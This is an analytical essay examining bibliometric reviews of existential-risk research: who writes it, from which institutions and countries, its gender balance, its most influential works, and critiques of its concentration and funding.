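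Papers that meet Riedel and Deibel's test probably make up a tiny share of ETO's collection. Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical safety papers in traditional formats for 2019. Even if ETO had only 3,000 articles for that year, well below its average of 7,500, those 92 would be about 3% of them. ETO's finding that safety makes up 2% of AI research often surprises people because it sounds so low. Papers that meet Riedel and Deibel's test would have made up only a few hundredths of one per cent of AI research in 2019.

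## Who writes the research, and where

Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have written or co-written more of the 1,105 documents in Jehn and colleagues' collection than anyone else. Baum, who heads GCRI, dominates the Foundations cluster of general and conceptual writing. Denkenberger studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, and many of the other prolific authors are also in the food security cluster. The main exception besides Baum is Milan Cirkovic, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom and has written a lot in both the Foundations and Artificial intelligence clusters.

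The two leaders and three co-authors wrote one of the two 2015 works that started the food security cluster.

### How one team can fill a ranking

The ranking is by number of documents, so a joint paper presumably counts in full for each of its authors. Five colleagues who wrote the same 12 papers together would each be credited with 12, and would rank above five philosophers who each wrote ten papers alone, even though the philosophers produced 50 papers in total. Food papers often have several authors, which probably explains part of that cluster's prominence. Splitting the credit for each paper among its authors would give a fairer ranking.

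Jehn and colleagues also compared the number of different authors in each cluster with the number of documents. They conclude that small groups write most of the documents in Foundations and especially in food security, but not in the other clusters.

In food security research, a low ratio of authors to documents means that the same authors keep appearing. It is weaker evidence of this in Foundations, where the ratio could be low simply because philosophers often write alone. A hundred papers by a hundred philosophers working alone would give one author per document, while a hundred papers by separate teams of five would give five.

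Some concentration is normal. In the network of AI safety and ethics papers, too, a few people have a great many co-authors.

### Four centres, two of them the reviewers' own

According to Jehn and colleagues, many of the most prolific authors are at ALLFED, GCRI or CSER, or were at the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute. This is a judgement by people who know the field, and OpenAlex can't easily confirm it because it mainly records universities and doesn't divide them into institutes. A paper from CSER, for example, appears under Cambridge. None of the four centres appears by name in the review's charts of institutions.

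Five of the review's nine authors work at ALLFED or CSER. The team also thanks Baum and Denkenberger, the top two people in its ranking, for comments on earlier drafts. According to the journal's statement, none of the authors has competing interests.

There is little reason to distrust the ranking of authors on these grounds, because anyone can repeat the count from the published data. The list of centres is slightly more open to doubt, since people tend to think first of the places they know. But almost anyone would include these four, and Jehn and colleagues treat the concentration as a problem, so they are unlikely to be promoting their employers.

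A less obvious bias comes from the search. CSER and GCRI have "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" in their names. If the full text that OpenAlex searches includes the title page, an article can match on its author's address alone. ALLFED has neither phrase in its name, so its papers would not match this way. The later filters would remove most articles on unrelated subjects, but a relevant paper that uses neither term in its argument could still get into the collection if it came from CSER or GCRI, and not if it came from another university.

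Sundaram and Mani compiled a wider list of institutions, which includes 14 university institutes that have existential risk as one focus among others. Eleven are in the United States, including institutes at Stanford, Harvard and Princeton, and the other three are in Sweden, Denmark and Germany.

Sundaram and Mani's shorter list of university institutes mainly dedicated to the subject has four entries: CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a graduate school of "human survivability" at Kyoto University, and a centre for philosophy and the future of humanity at Peking University. The Oxford institute has closed, so two of the remaining three are in Asia. Yet elsewhere in the same report, Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks. They may have meant that the Asian institutes don't use the field's two terms. If so, a keyword search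 for those terms would probably miss much of what the institutes publish.

### Counting countries

Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications in Jehn and colleagues' collection. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially, and the vast majority of authors are in OECD countries, which are mostly rich.

Sundaram and Mani give these shares for their Scopus results:

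| Where the authors work | Share of publications |
|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 64.8% |
| Other European countries | 38.8% |
| Southern and Southeast Asia | 3.6% |
| South America | 3.4% |
| Africa | 1.1% |

The shares add up to 111.7%, even without Canada, Australia, China or Japan, probably because a paper with authors in several countries counts once for each country.

The 2025 review's nine authors, for example, gave addresses in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands, so the paper would add 1 to each country's total. If each author counted as a ninth of a paper instead, the United States and the United Kingdom would together get 67% of it, Germany 22% and the Netherlands 11%.

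The same double counting could affect the 64.8%. If Sundaram and Mani added the American share to the British one, they counted a paper by a Harvard author and an Oxford author twice. The share of papers with at least one author in either country would then be lower, though it would fall below half only if about one paper in seven had authors in both. Jehn and colleagues don't explain how they divided joint papers, so the difference between 60% and 64.8% doesn't mean much.

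The figures for poorer regions rest on very few papers. The two Scopus searches found between 455 and 586 different documents. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but its 1.1% share is only five or six papers, a number that one new research group could double in a year.

Both searches used English phrases, which favours English-speaking countries. The United States and the United Kingdom clearly dominate the writing that uses these terms, but it is harder to tell how unusual that is, because neither study compares its shares with those for a similar subject, such as English-language philosophy or disaster research. The figures also reflect where researchers work rather than where they come from, so a Kenyan researcher at Cambridge counts towards the United Kingdom's share.

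### Gender

About 75% of the authors in Jehn and colleagues' collection are men. The share is about 85% in the food security cluster, and men are also a large majority in the foundations, artificial intelligence, and risk management clusters. Only the pandemic and biotechnology clusters are close to evenly balanced. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman.

The absence of women from the top ten may mostly reflect the gender imbalance among authors. If 75% of authors are men, ten chosen at random will all be men about 6% of the time. If 85% are men, as in the cluster that many of the top ten come from, this happens about 20% of the time. So the top ten is weak evidence that women in the field find it harder than men to become prolific, though that may well be true.

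Jehn and colleagues got these figures by using software to guess gender from first names. They acknowledge that this method can be wrong about individuals and leaves out people who are neither men nor women, but argue that individual mistakes don't matter because they report only totals. That is true only if the mistakes in each direction roughly cancel out. Mistakes can happen when a name's usual gender varies by country, as with Andrea, which is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany.

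Names that the program can't classify are another possible problem, especially when a database has only an author's initials. Suppose it classifies 80 of 100 authors and finds that 60 of those 80, or 75%, are men. The true share of men among the 100 could be anywhere from 60%, if the other 20 are all women, to 80%, if they are all men, so men would be a clear majority either way.

The share of men also depends on whether somebody with ten papers counts once or ten times, which Jehn and colleagues don't specify. In a group of 30 men and 20 women, if five of the men have ten papers each and everyone else has one, men are 60% of the people but 79% of the names on the papers. Counting people once per paper could inflate men's share in food security in particular, because a few men wrote so much of that research.

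However, the share of men may be higher than 75% among people whose main subject is existential risk. The two clusters with the most even gender balance, on pandemics and biotechnology, include papers that have little to do with existential risk, and removing those papers would probably raise the overall share of men.

Jehn and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the field's roots in philosophy and technical subjects with few women, to biased professional networks, and to a shortage of women in senior positions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Comparing each cluster with the discipline it draws on would help to do so. If 85% of the authors in the relevant branches of engineering are also men, the imbalance among food researchers may come from engineering.

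### The most influential works

Most of the field's most prolific authors did not write its best-known works. A referee of Jehn and colleagues' manuscript considered influence more relevant than output and asked which papers or books were most influential. In the published review article, Jehn and colleagues identify three works that stand out on citations and on OpenAlex's relevance score: Bostrom's 2002 paper, Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book, and Ord's *The Precipice*. On this basis, they name Bostrom, Ord and Cirkovic as the most impactful researchers to date.

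Cirkovic is the only one of the three they also single out as prolific. But his place among the most influential depends on an edited book, and many of its citations are presumably to chapters by other people.

The relevance score is also a questionable measure of influence, because it depends on how well a document matches the search. Jehn and colleagues describe the documents they selected by this score as ones that mention the two terms often. The referee also suggested Carl Sagan's warnings about nuclear winter, which reached a huge audience in the 1980s. The warnings predate the field's terms, so they are unlikely to rank highly in this collection, however influential they were.

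### Why there is no common journal

*Futures* and *AI & Society* are among the journals with the most papers in the collection, but neither covers the whole field. According to Jehn and colleagues, *Futures* appears only in the Foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* only in the Artificial intelligence cluster and the cluster on reasoning about risk.

The word "only" is too strong, because their Governance cluster includes a 2023 paper by Carayannis and Draper on a global peace treaty in *AI & Society*. They probably mean that each journal is among the most common outlets only in those clusters. That is still good evidence of fragmentation, since someone who read every issue of *Futures* would see very little of the field's work on AI or pandemics.

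Jehn and colleagues mention regular conferences at Stanford and Cambridge, but almost all of the field's conferences are in the United States or the United Kingdom, so researchers elsewhere have to travel far to meet others in the field. A new journal that is free for both authors and readers, or a curated collection of preprints, would probably help these researchers more than another conference in either country.

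They also give two reasons against starting a journal. The field may be too small to support one, and papers in other fields' journals reach people who wouldn't read a specialist journal. The second reason seems stronger, because readers of climate or nuclear research already have their own journals and little reason to read another. A curated list of papers published elsewhere would avoid both problems.

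### The case against concentration

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that it matters who does this research because researchers' values affect what counts as a risk. They describe most of the field as based in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and disproportionately supported by billionaires and millionaires. The Future of Humanity Institute, for example, had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder founded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

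Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being, and with strong longtermism, which can put the far future ahead of people alive today. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, a permanent failure to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. They point out that this would include a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, and they doubt that many people would put such a future in the same category as extinction.

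They accept that an unusual view can be correct, but worry that a small group's values could shape policy for people who don't share them, because the view's supporters increasingly advise governments and the United Nations on dangers that affect everyone. They want the field to become more diverse and the public to help evaluate the policies it recommends.

The authorship figures only partly support this criticism, which fits the most cited authors, Bostrom and Ord, much better than the most prolific ones. Preparing to feed people after a nuclear war does not require transhumanist beliefs, and Baum has argued that most measures against global catastrophe are worthwhile for their near-term benefits alone. The approach would therefore look less dominant if measured by papers rather than citations.

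Cremer and Kemp compare citation counts from Google Scholar. In May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations combined, while a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, one of the few to propose a different framework, had 24. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and the papers' ages are a big reason why. Bostrom's two papers had been out for about 27 years combined, which gives about 39 citations per paper per year, against about eight for the newer one. This reduces the gap from 44-fold to about fivefold, which is still large. Some of Bostrom's citations will also come from critics, including Cremer and Kemp.

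The field's history gives their argument some further support. Beard and Hobson write that around 2000 a group of transhumanists first brought together the various concerns about human extinction. The field has since broadened, but Beard and Hobson still see the founders' influence in its attention to AI and biotechnology and in its common ethical assumptions.

### How far the replies succeed

A few centres will dominate a new field at first, wherever they happen to be. Sundaram and Mani date the Future of Humanity Institute to 2005, and CSER and GCRI to 2011. The field's youth explains the American and British concentration well for the few papers of 2010, but less convincingly for the much larger output of 2023. If youth were the main cause, the American and British share should be falling as the field grows, which somebody could check with the review's published data.

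Keyword searches also exaggerate the concentration, because they favour centres that use the keywords. Jehn and colleagues give the example of the University of Helsinki, whose researchers study catastrophic shocks to the world's food supply. Their work is quite similar to some research in the food security cluster, but it is easy to miss because they don't present it as research on global catastrophic risk. A search by subject would probably find many more such groups and a wider spread of countries.

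This is a strong reply to anyone who uses the figures to describe all research on global catastrophes, but a weaker one to Cremer and Kemp. They are concerned with the people who define existential risk and advise governments about it, and searching for people who use the term is a roughly suitable way to find them.

In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022) ask how diverse the field is and how greater diversity could help it. They explore why people might answer differently, without giving a definitive answer themselves. Jehn and colleagues report that people outside the United States and the United Kingdom find it hard to start working on the subject. They recommend mentoring, regional research centres and funding for researchers in other countries.

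Much of this debate takes place inside the centres it is about. Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER when they wrote their critique. Kemp and Sundaram then helped write the 2025 review, which cites their earlier criticism, and Sundaram also co-wrote the report with the Scopus figures. Critics can evidently work at the main centres, but the discussion is missing people who tried to enter the field from elsewhere and gave up.

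In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, the forum post announcing the paper, Cremer, though an insider, describes losing friends, collaborators and mentors over the criticism. The disputes included whether funders would turn against the authors and their institutions. This is one side's account, and a fear of losing funding isn't evidence that anyone withdrew it. Open Philanthropy later funded the review by Jehn and colleagues, which repeats some of the same complaints in milder terms.
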